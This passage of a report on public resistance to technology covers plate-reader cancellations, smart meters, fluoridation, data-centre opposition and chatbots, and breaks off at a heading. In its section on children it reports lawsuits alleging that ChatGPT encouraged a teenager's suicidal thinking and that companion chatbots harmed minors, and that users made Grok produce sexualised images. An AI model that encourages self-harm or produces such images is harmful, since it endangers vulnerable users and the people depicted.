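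The worst known harm did not lead to a ban either. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter. Detroit restricted the software but kept it. New Orleans banned it in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022, when violent crime was high. Voters and councillors seem to weigh intrusion against safety, and changes in crime can shift that balance.

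### The revolt against number-plate readers

The largest American backlash against surveillance cameras is against automated license plate readers. These cameras photograph the back of each passing vehicle and record its plate number with the time and place. Police can search the records for a particular car, and when towns share their records, a search may reveal the car's movements over hundreds of miles. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, dominates this market, with contracts at more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies according to Michigan Public (2026).

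The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm suing two cities over warrantless searches of plate-reader records, lists 284 local governments that had cancelled plate-reader contracts by 22 October 2026. Only 21 of the cancellations date from 2025, when the list begins. Other counts differ because they use different rules. Fortune (2026) reported that the campaign group DeFlock had counted just over 90 cities by late August, while TechSpot (2026) quoted a tally of 165 for less than eight months of 2026. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and institutions other than governments, while the Institute for Justice leaves out pauses and switches to another supplier.

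Nearly every entry on the Institute's list comes with a reason, and objections from residents are the commonest. In Wylie, Texas, 700 people signed a petition. In Glocester, Rhode Island, residents packed the town hall, and in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, the council rescinded its contract a day after approving it. Other entries are more specific:

- Woodburn, Oregon, ended its contract after an audit revealed access by the federal immigration agency, ICE.
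- Bridgewater, a small town in Virginia, cancelled after journalists revealed that police across the country had searched its data millions of times.
- Chandler, Arizona, found misuse in an audit.
- Cumberland, Rhode Island, cancelled after a lawsuit over a false arrest.

Some of the 284 cancellations had little to do with intrusion. Several Florida counties cancelled because the state had revoked permits for roadside cameras. Itasca County in Minnesota called its cameras "easy money to cut". The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the cameras had become less useful now that other local governments had dropped them, so some cancellations are partly a result of earlier ones. The stated reasons also come from the officials themselves, and a police chief who wants to save money may prefer to say he is responding to the community.

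Flock responds that new city partnerships have outpaced non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. If "non-renewals" covered all 165 cancellations in the TechSpot tally, the company would have signed some 1,650 new cities in under eight months, a third of its customer base. It may be leaving out contracts that towns ended early, which make up most of the Institute's list. But Flock is right that most customers have stayed, since even 284 cancellations would be only about 6% of 5,000 customers. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) contrasts Mountain View, California, which left after unauthorised access to its data, with Dunwoody, Georgia, which kept its cameras.

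Plate readers had identified cars and stored their movements for years before 2026, so those abilities cannot explain the timing of the backlash. By then, new information had emerged about who was using the records. As federal immigration arrests increased, residents began to fear that local cameras were helping with deportations. In August 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that more than 50 officers had faced accusations, charges or convictions for misusing plate readers, some of them for tracking former partners. Flock cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven and required officers to enter a case code before searching. The council in Barnstable, Massachusetts, still voted 7–3 to leave Flock because the new safeguards "fell short".

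A single event can get too much credit for a backlash. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) links a Super Bowl advertisement for Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, to a run of cancellations by cities including Flagstaff, Arizona. But the Institute for Justice dates Flagstaff's vote to December 2025, two months before the game.

San Diego is the clearest case of people changing their minds. The city had used Flock's readers since 2023, and its council renewed their authorisation in 2025. Then it emerged that the police department's internal investigators had used them to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The department said this use was authorised. On 16 November 2026, after hours of almost unanimous public opposition, the council voted unanimously to end the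 contract, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Three members had switched sides since 2025, two of them after learning of the tracking. The council also voted 5–2 to withdraw authorisation for the smart streetlights. It renewed dozens of other police surveillance technologies the same night, so the members had not turned against surveillance in general.

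Plymouth, Minnesota, cancelled its Flock contract after its cameras wrongly flagged a motoring journalist, who could publicise the case himself (Feder, 2026, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*). The company was slow to remove the equipment, so the police chief unplugged it. Tempe, Arizona, switched off all 33 of its licence plate readers in August and decided not to hire another supplier, though Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*, warns that rival companies sell similar systems. The cancellations continued in December, when the council president in Columbus, Ohio, announced that the city would let its contract lapse, citing broken public trust (Focal News, 2026, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*).

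### What turned acceptance into revolt

Identification, secrecy, targeting and data sharing could each explain why people turned against some cameras.

| Deployment | Automatic identification | Secrecy | Targeting | Data sharing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British street cameras, 1990s | Rare | Little; officials advertised them | Uneven, but hard to see | Mostly local | Wide support |
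| British national plate-reader network, 2000s | Yes | Little public debate | All drivers | National | Little protest |
| Project Champion, 2010 | Mostly yes | False account of its purpose | Mainly Muslim districts | Counter-terrorism police | Removed before use |
| San Diego's first smart streetlights | No | Residents learned late of police use | No single group | City police | Switched off in 2020 |
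| Flock readers, 2025–26 | Yes | Towns often unaware of outside searches | Fears for immigrants and for officers' former partners | Nationwide | 284 cancelled contracts; most customers stayed |

Neither automatic identification nor national data sharing is enough to cause a revolt, since the British network had both. San Diego's streetlights show that automatic identification isn't necessary either. In each of the resisted deployments, people discovered that a system served a purpose they had not agreed to. Streetlights meant to save energy supplied evidence to police, and plate readers bought to find stolen cars helped officers follow former partners.

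A change of purpose is not enough to provoke a backlash either. In 2007 the British government gave London's police live access to the congestion-charge cameras for counter-terrorism work, and Londoners hardly protested. The government itself announced the change, and it applied to every driver in the zone. Secret changes seem to matter most when people can also name someone the new purpose threatens, such as a Muslim neighbour, an immigrant or an officer's former wife. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but only a hypothesis, because it rests on a handful of cases, most of them known because they ended badly.

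### Children

Parents can feel an intrusion on their children as strongly as one on themselves, even if they never use the technology. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, a service offering companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character in long conversations. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility.

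Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlements left undecided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. Unhappy teenagers may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so a list of such cases cannot show how often chatbots make things worse.

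New York and California quickly passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules. It also requires a reminder to take a break every three hours for users the company knows are minors, and it lets people sue over violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether.

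A few bereaved parents testified to legislators and spoke to the press, with transcripts of their children's conversations, but no mass movement backed these laws. Intrusion on children can therefore change decisions without organised mass action, perhaps because few politicians want to argue the other side. Campaigners know how persuasive messages about children are, so a bill's focus on children doesn't prove that children's safety is its sponsors' only concern.

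New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, Education Week reported that month in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. New York had also blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, but it dropped that ban within months.

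Pupils who can't use chatbots in class may well use them at home. Parents can at least try to set rules there, but children have to attend school and do the work teachers set. School bans on chatbots therefore look like resistance to intimacy with AI that someone else has chosen for the child. But schools also worry about cheating and about pupils letting software do their thinking, so the bans aren't clear evidence of that resistance.

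Sexualised deepfakes, fake images that show a real person naked or in a sexual act, are a purer case of intrusion because the victim may never have used the software. In 2023 a classmate made such images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and shared them on Snapchat. Berry and her mother campaigned for what became the Take It Down Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 409 votes to 2 and the president signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of women and children with it around the new year of 2026.

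The kind of software that makes deepfakes also makes pictures of landscapes and imaginary people, which provoke no comparable demand for criminal penalties. Because the technology is the same but deepfakes have an identifiable victim, they are some of the best evidence that personal intrusion contributes to backlash. But the reaction to them was legislation that almost nobody opposed, so crowds had little to protest against.

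### Intimacy by choice

Intimacy alone does not explain backlash, because phones and chatbots can collect more intimate information than plate readers but have met less resistance. A plate reader records a car when it drives past, while a phone can record its owner's position all day and may sit beside the bed at night. Over a billion people use AI, and many tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and fears.

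Some close comparisons suggest that people object less to technology they have agreed to use. Millions of people unlock their phones with their faces, yet cities have banned the police from using software that compares faces in much the same way. Smart electricity meters reveal far less than a phone does, but they have caused bitter disputes where utilities installed them without asking. Consent to an app is weak, since few people read the terms and nobody can negotiate them, so people may simply value being able to stop using it. Consent can't explain the acceptance of British street cameras, however, because pedestrians never individually agreed to them.

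Visible benefit explains those cases better. People thought the cameras would catch criminals, just as a chatbot's users get an answer within seconds. This fits the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, in which perceived benefit counted for more than perceived risk. A plate reader's benefits are real but remote for most drivers. Flock says its cameras helped to close about a million investigations and find some 10,000 missing people in a year, but a driver who has never been a victim of crime sees only a camera. Benefit doesn't explain San Diego's reversal, though, because the readers were about as useful in November 2026 as they had been a year earlier, when the council approved them.

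The evidence that gradual adoption prevents backlash is weaker. CCTV moved from shops to streets over a quarter of a century, and phones gained sensors one model at a time, so people may have grown used to each step. But plate readers also spread town by town for years, and they still provoked a backlash once people learned how officers were using them.

On this evidence, people tolerate intimate uses of AI that they have chosen, and imposed surveillance that they believe protects them from someone else. This tolerance should fail if their private information reaches someone they never had in mind. One test came in November 2025, when a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. Users did not revolt, though they might have regarded this as a serious breach of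 confidence. Hardly any of them could know whether their own conversations were in the sample, and no one could point to anyone the disclosure had harmed.

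## Mandates and the right to refuse: fluoridation and smart meters

People who dislike a chatbot can stop using it, but a household that objects to what its council adds to the tap water has to keep buying bottled water or a filter. Fluoridation, the addition of fluoride to public water to reduce tooth decay, has divided American towns since the 1950s. Electricity companies met similar resistance around 2010, when they began replacing household meters with "smart" ones. Opponents of both worried about their health and also complained that nobody had asked them.

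### Decisions and exposures

A specific body, such as a council or a utility company, imposes a mandate on a set date. People who breathe exhaust fumes have no more choice than people who drink fluoridated water, but thousands of drivers produce the fumes, and there is no announced start date. The psychometric studies can't distinguish this kind of involuntary exposure from a mandate, because their scale measures only whether people take a risk voluntarily.

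Fluoride occurs naturally in some water supplies and is added to others. Martin (1989), in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy*, notes that 1 to 2% of the world's water supplies naturally contain at least one part per million of fluoride, roughly the concentration American towns were aiming for. Campaigners have paid much less attention to towns with natural fluoride than to towns that add it. People may trust natural substances more, which is one of Sandman's outrage factors. Added fluoride is also easier to oppose, because campaigners only need the council to stop adding it and they know which meeting to attend.

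### When voters decided

American towns tried fluoridation in the 1940s and adopted it much more widely in the 1950s, when public resistance suddenly appeared. Opponents said that dentists exaggerated the benefits, that fluoride might harm some people, and that adding it was compulsory medication. They contrasted fluoride with chlorine, which treats the water rather than the people who drink it.

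Chlorination is as compulsory as fluoridation and comes through the same pipes, yet it has provoked far less opposition. Campaigns against pasteurised milk also faded. So compulsion alone is not enough to cause a backlash. Fluoridation may be easier to oppose because people can get fluoride from toothpaste, tablets or salt, and can reasonably ask why it needs to be in the water. Its promoters also spoke mostly about children's teeth, which gave many adults little reason to expect a benefit themselves.

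*The Politics of Community Conflict* (1969), by Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal, is the largest study of these disputes and covers more than 700 American cities. Cities were most likely to adopt fluoridation when officials could decide with little public involvement. Voters usually rejected it in referendums, and they were still rejecting about two-thirds of proposals in the 1980s.

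Part of this gap comes from the way proposals reach the ballot. A council can quickly approve fluoridation when nobody objects, but councillors may prefer to let voters decide when residents are already angry, so the most contested proposals tend to go to referendums. Crain and his colleagues made a better comparison by looking at forms of city government, which most cities had chosen for reasons unrelated to fluoride. Cities whose local candidates represented political parties tended to adopt fluoridation. In cities with non-partisan elections, citizens could take part more easily, disputes more often led to a referendum, and fewer proposals succeeded.

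This comparison is better evidence about residents' opportunity to oppose fluoridation than about their motives. Residents of party-run cities may have disliked fluoridation just as much, but they had no vote on it.

Crain and his colleagues also found that the most educated cities had the most trouble with fluoridation. But within Portland, Oregon, and Wichita, Kansas, precincts with more college graduates gave fluoridation more support. Both findings can be true, because a city with many graduates may have more people who know how to run a campaign, even if most of its graduates vote for fluoride.

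### Alienation and confusion

Most early researchers assumed that fluoridation was good for people, so they looked for something unusual about its opponents. Their favourite explanation was alienation, the idea that people who felt powerless voted against fluoridation to strike at doctors, officials and anyone else who seemed to run their lives. Interviews with campaign leaders and surveys of attitudes gave the idea some support.

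Critics, including Crain and his colleagues, pointed out that leaders and their leaflets may not represent ordinary voters, and that the surveys were small. Middle-class cities where citizens had plenty of influence were also more likely to reject fluoridation, the opposite of what a theory of powerlessness predicts. Alienation also can't easily explain why towns often voted against fluoridation after polls taken before the campaign had shown large majorities for it. People don't become alienated in a few weeks, although a campaign could give alienated people a reason to vote while contented supporters stay at home.

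The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky thought voters were confused about fluoridation. They heard one thing from the American Dental Association and another from bodies with names like the American Academy of Nutrition, and couldn't tell how much authority each had, so they made what looked like the safe choice and voted no.

Votes on ending fluoridation help show what "safe" means, because fluoride is the familiar choice in those towns. In March 2024, voters in Rutland, Vermont, kept it by 2,031 to 1,334, according to ADA News' *ADA program helps voters reject anti-fluoridation measure*. Brigham City, Utah, which had fluoridated its water since 1965, voted to keep it in 2023 (ADA News, *Utah city defeats ballot measure to remove fluoride from drinking water*). Voters in doubt may therefore prefer whatever they already have. The results fit poorly with a simple theory that mandates provoke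 backlash, since fluoride was compulsory in Rutland too. But dentists campaigned hard in both places, and their association, which publishes *ADA News*, has more reason to write about its victories than its defeats.

Martin objects that researchers treated a vote against fluoridation as a mistake to be explained. He doubts much of the scientific case for fluoridation, but this objection doesn't depend on those doubts. A voter can accept that fluoride prevents tooth decay and still think that a council shouldn't treat people without their consent.

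### The bans of 2025

Statewide bans on fluoridation took effect in Utah in May 2025 and in Florida that July, ending towns' power to decide for themselves. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called fluoridation "forced medication", much as opponents had in the 1950s. ProPublica reported that Oklahoma's governor had told state agencies to stop promoting fluoridation while they reviewed it, and that at least four communities in Alabama had ended it. Oklahoma's order cited the "Make America Healthy Again" initiative of the federal health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, a longstanding critic of fluoridation.

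The benefit of fluoridation is probably smaller than it used to be. A 2024 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, concluded that starting fluoridation today may spare each child, on average, about a quarter of a decayed baby tooth. Studies from before 1975, when fluoride toothpaste was less common, found much larger effects. The US National Toxicology Program concluded in 2024, with moderate confidence, that exposure above 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. American towns aim for 0.7 milligrams, and the programme found too little evidence to say whether that amount affects children's IQ. The main dental and medical associations still support fluoridation.

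The American Dental Association (2025) answers the charge of compulsion by saying that a community may protect its health even over individual objections. Utah's legislature also overrode people when it banned fluoridation, including the voters of Brigham City, who had chosen to keep it less than two years earlier. A ban can therefore be a mandate too, though a milder one, because getting fluoride from toothpaste is easier than removing it from tap water.

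Withdrawing fluoride can also cause a backlash. Commissioners in Pinellas County, Florida, voted in 2011 to stop adding it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Battles over water fluoridation spread across the country* describes how a local newspaper then urged voters to remove two of the commissioners, and voters did. The county restored fluoridation in 2013 and kept it until the state ban.

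### The Dutch meter

A smart meter records electricity use at short intervals and sends the readings to the local grid operator. Detailed readings can show when people get up, cook and go out. Dutch ministers started planning for smart meters in 2006, partly to comply with a European directive on saving energy, although the directive didn't require the meters to be compulsory.

Cuijpers and Koops (2012), in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe*, describe the two bills that followed in 2008. The bills would require every household to accept a meter that reported electricity use every 15 minutes and gas use every hour, and would let the grid company cut off the supply remotely. Refusing a meter would be an economic offence, punishable by a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison.

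The national data protection authority objected that June. The minister then agreed that energy suppliers would need a customer's consent to see the 15-minute readings, though they would still receive daily ones. This satisfied the authority, and the lower house passed both bills in July with little further discussion of privacy.

The Dutch consumers' association was not satisfied and asked Colette Cuijpers and Bert-Jaap Koops, legal scholars at Tilburg University, to test the bills against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, family and the home. Under Article 8, a government must show that any interference with privacy is necessary in a democratic society. The Tilburg report of October 2008 concluded that the Dutch government had not done so. If the purpose was to help people save energy, a display inside the house might work as well as sending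 the data to a company and back. The government had also offered little evidence that every household needed a meter, or that energy fraud was common enough to justify a remote switch in each meter.

On 7 April 2009 the Senate refused to accept the bills unless the minister changed them. Compulsion and the prison sentence alarmed the senators most. Under the revised law, which passed in February 2011, a household could choose between four arrangements:

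- keep its old meter
- have a smart meter but tell the grid company not to read it
- accept a standard set of readings, about one every two months
- consent to more detailed readings

Cuijpers and Koops were describing the influence of their own report, so they may have overstated it. The dispute was also only partly a mass backlash, because it took place mainly among scholars, politicians and a consumer group. But the penalties surely made the consumer group's case easier to explain, since it is easier to have a view on prison for refusing a meter than on how often the meter should send its readings.

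Smart meters spread through the Netherlands even though people had the right to refuse them. In 2017, about 10% of consumers refused one and 2% had remote readings turned off, according to Van Aubel and Poll's *Smart metering in the Netherlands*. By the end of 2024, 91% of the country's low-voltage electricity meters were smart, according to *Het fundament van onze maatschappij* (2025) by Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid companies. Some other European countries got closer to 100%, but Germany, where most households were also free to refuse, had reached only 2%, according to ACER's *Smart meter roll-out across the EU-27 and Norway in 2024* (2025). The most likely reason for the difference is that the Dutch companies set out to offer every home a meter, so people had to act to avoid one.

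### Locked meters in British Columbia

In North America, opposition to smart meters came from people much further outside expert circles. *Smart meters and public acceptance* (Hess, 2014) examined the websites of 75 American and Canadian groups that opposed the meters. Health was the only or main complaint of 31 groups, most of them worried about radio waves from wireless meters. The other 44 combined health with other complaints, nearly always privacy and often cost or the risk of fire. Only seven groups were clearly right-wing, and they focused on privacy and government intrusion.

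Hess also searched for news reports from seven American states and British Columbia. He found 499 and kept 120 after removing duplicates and reports that didn't discuss public concern. About 78% of the 120 mentioned health, while cost and privacy each appeared in roughly a third. Cost tended to come up early in a programme, and health after the meters were installed.

These figures probably exaggerate the importance of health. Hess found the 75 groups through a list kept by the EMF Safety Network, which campaigns about electromagnetic fields, so groups that cared only about bills or privacy were less likely to be on it. The news reports don't have that problem, but reporters may find illness a more interesting story than data. Michigan's utility regulator collected 397 public comments, and health came first, in 77% of the objections, followed by privacy at 49%. People who write to a regulator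 aren't typical either, but the order is the same in all three sources.

British Columbia had the most active Canadian movement against smart meters. The provincial government set a 2012 deadline for installing them, prevented the utilities commission from reviewing the project, and gave customers no way to refuse. Some people locked their old meters and put up signs. The power company, BC Hydro, sent them letters saying it would break the locks, which caused much wider outrage. By 2013, 59 municipalities had passed resolutions calling for a halt or a right to refuse. In January 2013, BC Hydro promised not to install the last 85,000 meters without the owners' permission. By then it had installed 1.7 million, about 95% of the total, and it would not remove them.

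Hess drew four hypotheses from these disputes:

- Opposition is stronger where a company installs meters quickly and customers can't opt out.
- Wireless meters provoke more opposition than wired ones.
- Parties out of power take up the cause, whether they are on the left or the right.
- Once customers can opt out, some opponents lose interest and others move on to related complaints.

The evidence for the effect of opt-outs is weaker than it looks. Hess chose the seven states because they had already adopted opt-outs, and British Columbia because its movement was very active, so he had no places with little opposition for comparison. Idaho comes closest. Its main electricity company used wired meters and collected readings four times a day, and Hess found only scattered individual complaints. That fits the hypothesis about wireless technology, but Hess doesn't say whether customers in Idaho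 could refuse the meters.

### How many people refuse

By 2016, at least 15 American states allowed customers to opt out of smart meters, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Amid Health, Privacy Fears, States Are Letting People Reject ‘Smart Meters’*. Few customers opted out, and many of those who did had to pay to do so.

| Place and year | Terms | Customers who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Maine, 2013 | $40, then $12 a month | 1% |
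| Nevada, 2013 | $53, then $9 a month | About 0.6% on a list to postpone installation |
| Vermont, 2013 | Free | 4% |
| Netherlands, 2017 | No penalty | About 10%, while another 2% had remote reading turned off |

One part of British Columbia reached 18.3%, the highest figure Hess reports. It may be high because the long fight had turned people against the meters, or because the district was already unusually hostile.

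A national survey found that about 20% of Americans strongly opposed having a smart meter installed, many times the share who later refused one in Maine or Vermont. Fees explain some of the difference, since a customer in Maine would have paid $184 in the first year to keep the old meter. But they can't explain why only 4% refused in Vermont, where refusing was free. Some people no doubt forgot or thought it wasn't worth a phone call, and others may have minded the meter less once they knew they could say no. We can't tell from these numbers how much each explanation matters, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that people were content.

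Fees also gave the remaining opponents something new to campaign against. In Maine, they won the right to opt out and then campaigned to make opting out free. In Maryland, legislator Glen Glass said, "There's no reason to charge someone for something they don't want," and planned a bill against the fees.

### AI without an off switch

OpenAI's users had a similar complaint in August 2025, when the company released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most people. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option, at first only for paying customers.

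*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, written on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Demands about users' rights appeared in 51.6% of posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with about 15% of the others.

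This evidence for the importance of mandates is weaker than it looks because it rests on only 31 posts with coercive wording, 16 of which mentioned rights. The posts came from 381 accounts, so a few prolific users could have written many of those 31. Lai sorted the posts using lists of words, and people who write "imposed" may also tend to write "consent". Posts that complained about losing a choice in plainer words were no more likely to mention rights. Every post came from the protest, so the study can't show why most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users never joined it.

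The protesters had little to gain by leaving, because another company's chatbot would not be GPT-4o. Most unwanted AI features are easier to avoid. In 2023 Snapchat pinned a chatbot to the top of everyone's chat list and let only paying subscribers remove it, which led to a wave of one-star reviews. Google offered no setting to turn off the AI summaries it added to search results in 2024, and in 2025 WhatsApp users couldn't remove a button for Meta's chatbot. People complained about all three features, but they could scroll past the summaries or leave the button alone, and they mostly did.

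A price increase makes a feature harder to ignore. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to household subscriptions and charged more for them. Customers could refuse by choosing a cheaper plan without Copilot, but Microsoft hadn't made that plan easy to find, and many didn't know about it. There was no mass protest, but in October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued, alleging that the company had misled about 2.7 million people. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

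Britain's plan for digital identity, which is not an AI system, met far more resistance than any of these features. In September 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that people would need a digital ID to prove their right to work. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it. Polling by More in Common found that supporters outnumbered opponents by 35 percentage points in early summer, but opponents led by 14 after the announcement. In January 2026 the government agreed to let workers prove their right to work in other ways.

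The fall in support resembles what happened in the fluoridation campaigns, where early majorities disappeared once people faced a real proposal. Compulsion may explain the fall, but Starmer was also unpopular, and his backing may have put people off. Still, the scheme was much more of a mandate than an AI button in an app. It had a named author and a deadline, and anyone who refused would have found it hard to get a job.

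### What an opt-out settles

An opt-out fully resolves a complaint only if refusing ends the harm to the person who refuses. It suits a household worried about its own electricity data. It helps less if someone fears radio waves, because the neighbours' meters keep transmitting. For that reason, Hess expected opt-outs to do less to reduce health-based opposition. With fluoridation, a town has to decide for everybody because households share a water supply.

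Some opt-outs also do less than they appear to. In *Opt-in, now that's clever!*, a response to the revised meter law, the Dutch computer scientist Hoepman (2011) pointed out that a meter that is "administratively off" might still send data on request. The grid company would only have promised not to request the data, and investigators might force it to. Hoepman wanted every new meter to arrive switched off, so that people who did nothing would keep their privacy, but under the law people who objected had to opt out themselves.

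An opt-out can quieten a dispute without changing much for most people. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit (leaving) and voice (staying to complain). An opt-out lets the people who care most leave, and they are often the ones who would have led a campaign. Everyone else keeps the meter, and fewer people remain to argue about what it records. But an opt-out is a real remedy for people who mainly objected to being forced.

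The right to refuse can also shrink once few people use it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Since 1 January 2026, people in the Netherlands can no longer refuse to have an old meter replaced, as the climate minister confirmed in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van den Berg (JA21)* (2026). They can still withhold their data, the main privacy concern in the Tilburg report, by having remote reading switched off or asking for a digital meter that doesn't transmit.

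More of them may use that right if companies find new purposes for the readings. CE Delft (2026), a Dutch consultancy, studied grid charges that would vary with the time of day and found that up to 15% of consumers would consider switching off their meter's transmissions. Only 2% had done so in 2017, though many who would consider it may not do it.

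## Visible sites and local costs: nuclear plants, data centres and robotaxis

The neighbours of a planned power station can hope to stop the whole project, whereas a household that locks its old electricity meter can't stop the company from fitting new ones on the rest of the street. The station's location is known, so the people who would live beside it know they are affected and can find one another. In most of the United States, a building that size also needs permission from the local government, which has to announce the request, hear objections in public and then vote, so opponents know where to go, whom to persuade and how long they have.

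Residents can also win on procedural grounds. In December 2023 the supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia, approved the rezoning for a vast data centre campus called the Digital Gateway after a hearing of about 27 hours. Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county hadn't advertised the hearing properly.

### Paying a village to take nuclear waste

Paying a community to accept a burden that benefits the whole country, as economists often suggest, can reduce local support. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports a 1993 survey by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee in Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate for a nuclear waste repository. Of 305 residents, 50.8% said they would accept the repository, but support fell to 24.6% when the interviewers repeated the question with a yearly payment for each resident. In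 a second survey, of 206 people, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a short account of the study, adds that the size of the offer made no difference, even though the sums went up to $8,700 a person.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought the money had crowded out a sense of duty. Suppose a resident accepts the repository when

d + m > b

where d is the value they place on doing their duty, m is the payment and b is the burden of living near the waste. In ordinary economics, raising m can only help. With crowding-out, d shrinks as soon as someone mentions m. A resident with a d of 10 and a b of 8 accepts the waste for nothing. If an offer worth 3 cuts their d to 4, the total is only 7, and they refuse.

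An offer of money might also make people suspect that the waste is more dangerous than they had thought. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents about this, few had drawn that conclusion. But the same people answered both questions within minutes of each other, and the interviewer named a sum that no one had negotiated. When the developer later offered Wolfenschiessen real compensation, the villagers voted for the repository. Voters in the surrounding canton then blocked it in 1995 and again in 2002. The surveys are good evidence that offering cash can backfire, but not that compensation never works.

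Governments can also avoid protest by building where residents are unlikely to organise. *Site Fights* (2008), by the political scientist Daniel Aldrich, examines the siting of nuclear plants, dams and airports in Japan, France and the United States. Aldrich found that Japanese planners, choosing among technically suitable places, favoured those with weak or declining civic groups, such as fishing cooperatives that were losing members. If he is right, some nuclear plants drew little protest because officials had chosen places with weak civic groups, and comparing peaceful and contested sites will understate how much people mind living near a reactor.

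Sweden let towns refuse to host the repository for its most radioactive waste. The nuclear industry's waste company, SKB, began looking for willing towns in 1992. It left Storuman and Malå after residents voted no in local referendums. Östhammar and Oskarshamn competed for the repository. SKB chose Östhammar in 2009, and the town's council consented in 2020. The industry had agreed to invest in both towns and to spend about three quarters of the money in whichever one lost, so the payment could hardly look like a bribe to take the waste. However, both towns already had nuclear plants, and many residents had worked in the industry or knew someone who did. The same method might well fail in a town new to nuclear power.

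### How opposition to data centres grew

A large AI data centre draws hundreds of megawatts of electricity, as much as a few hundred thousand homes, and may cover more land than a small town. By mid-2026, companies were planning some 1,500 data centres across the United States, and more than 800 groups were fighting them, according to Teirstein and Yoder in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*.

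The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the AI security company 10a Labs. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years and found 142 opposition groups in 24 states. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports 396 groups by the end of 2025 and 833, in 49 states, three months later. In the spring of 2025, the project counted 20 blocked or delayed proposals, two thirds of those it was then following (quoted in Fortune, 2026). *Q1 2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) and *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) give later totals.

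| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

These totals are easy to misread. Most of the value in the first report, $46 billion of the $64 billion, belonged to projects that opponents had delayed but that might still go ahead. The dollar figures are developers' announced plans, which often shrink even without protests. The 75 projects are about one in twenty of the roughly 1,500 planned. Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports to companies that worry about opposition, which gives it a reason to make opposition look important, though its own figures fell by nearly half between the first and second quarters of 2026.

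Outright cancellations are rarer. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites figures from another tracker, Relae, showing that community opposition stopped 16 projects between July and September 2026, up from seven in the same months of 2025. Local governments used their ordinary powers over land to stop 11 of the 16, refusing permission for seven and blocking four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

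The withdrawals are harder to interpret. In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments gave up on a 250-megawatt campus of six buildings, each about 70 feet tall. Residents had petitioned, protested and attended meetings, but the company blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, argue that ageing power grids and connection delays threaten the building boom far more than residents do. That is probably true of the total amount built, but a ban can end a project permanently, which a connection delay seldom does.

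Property developers have noticed the opposition. Andy Cvengros, who helps run the data centre business at the estate agency JLL, told Fortune that in seven or eight of his recent deals, opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put signs in people's yards.

### Moratoria and votes

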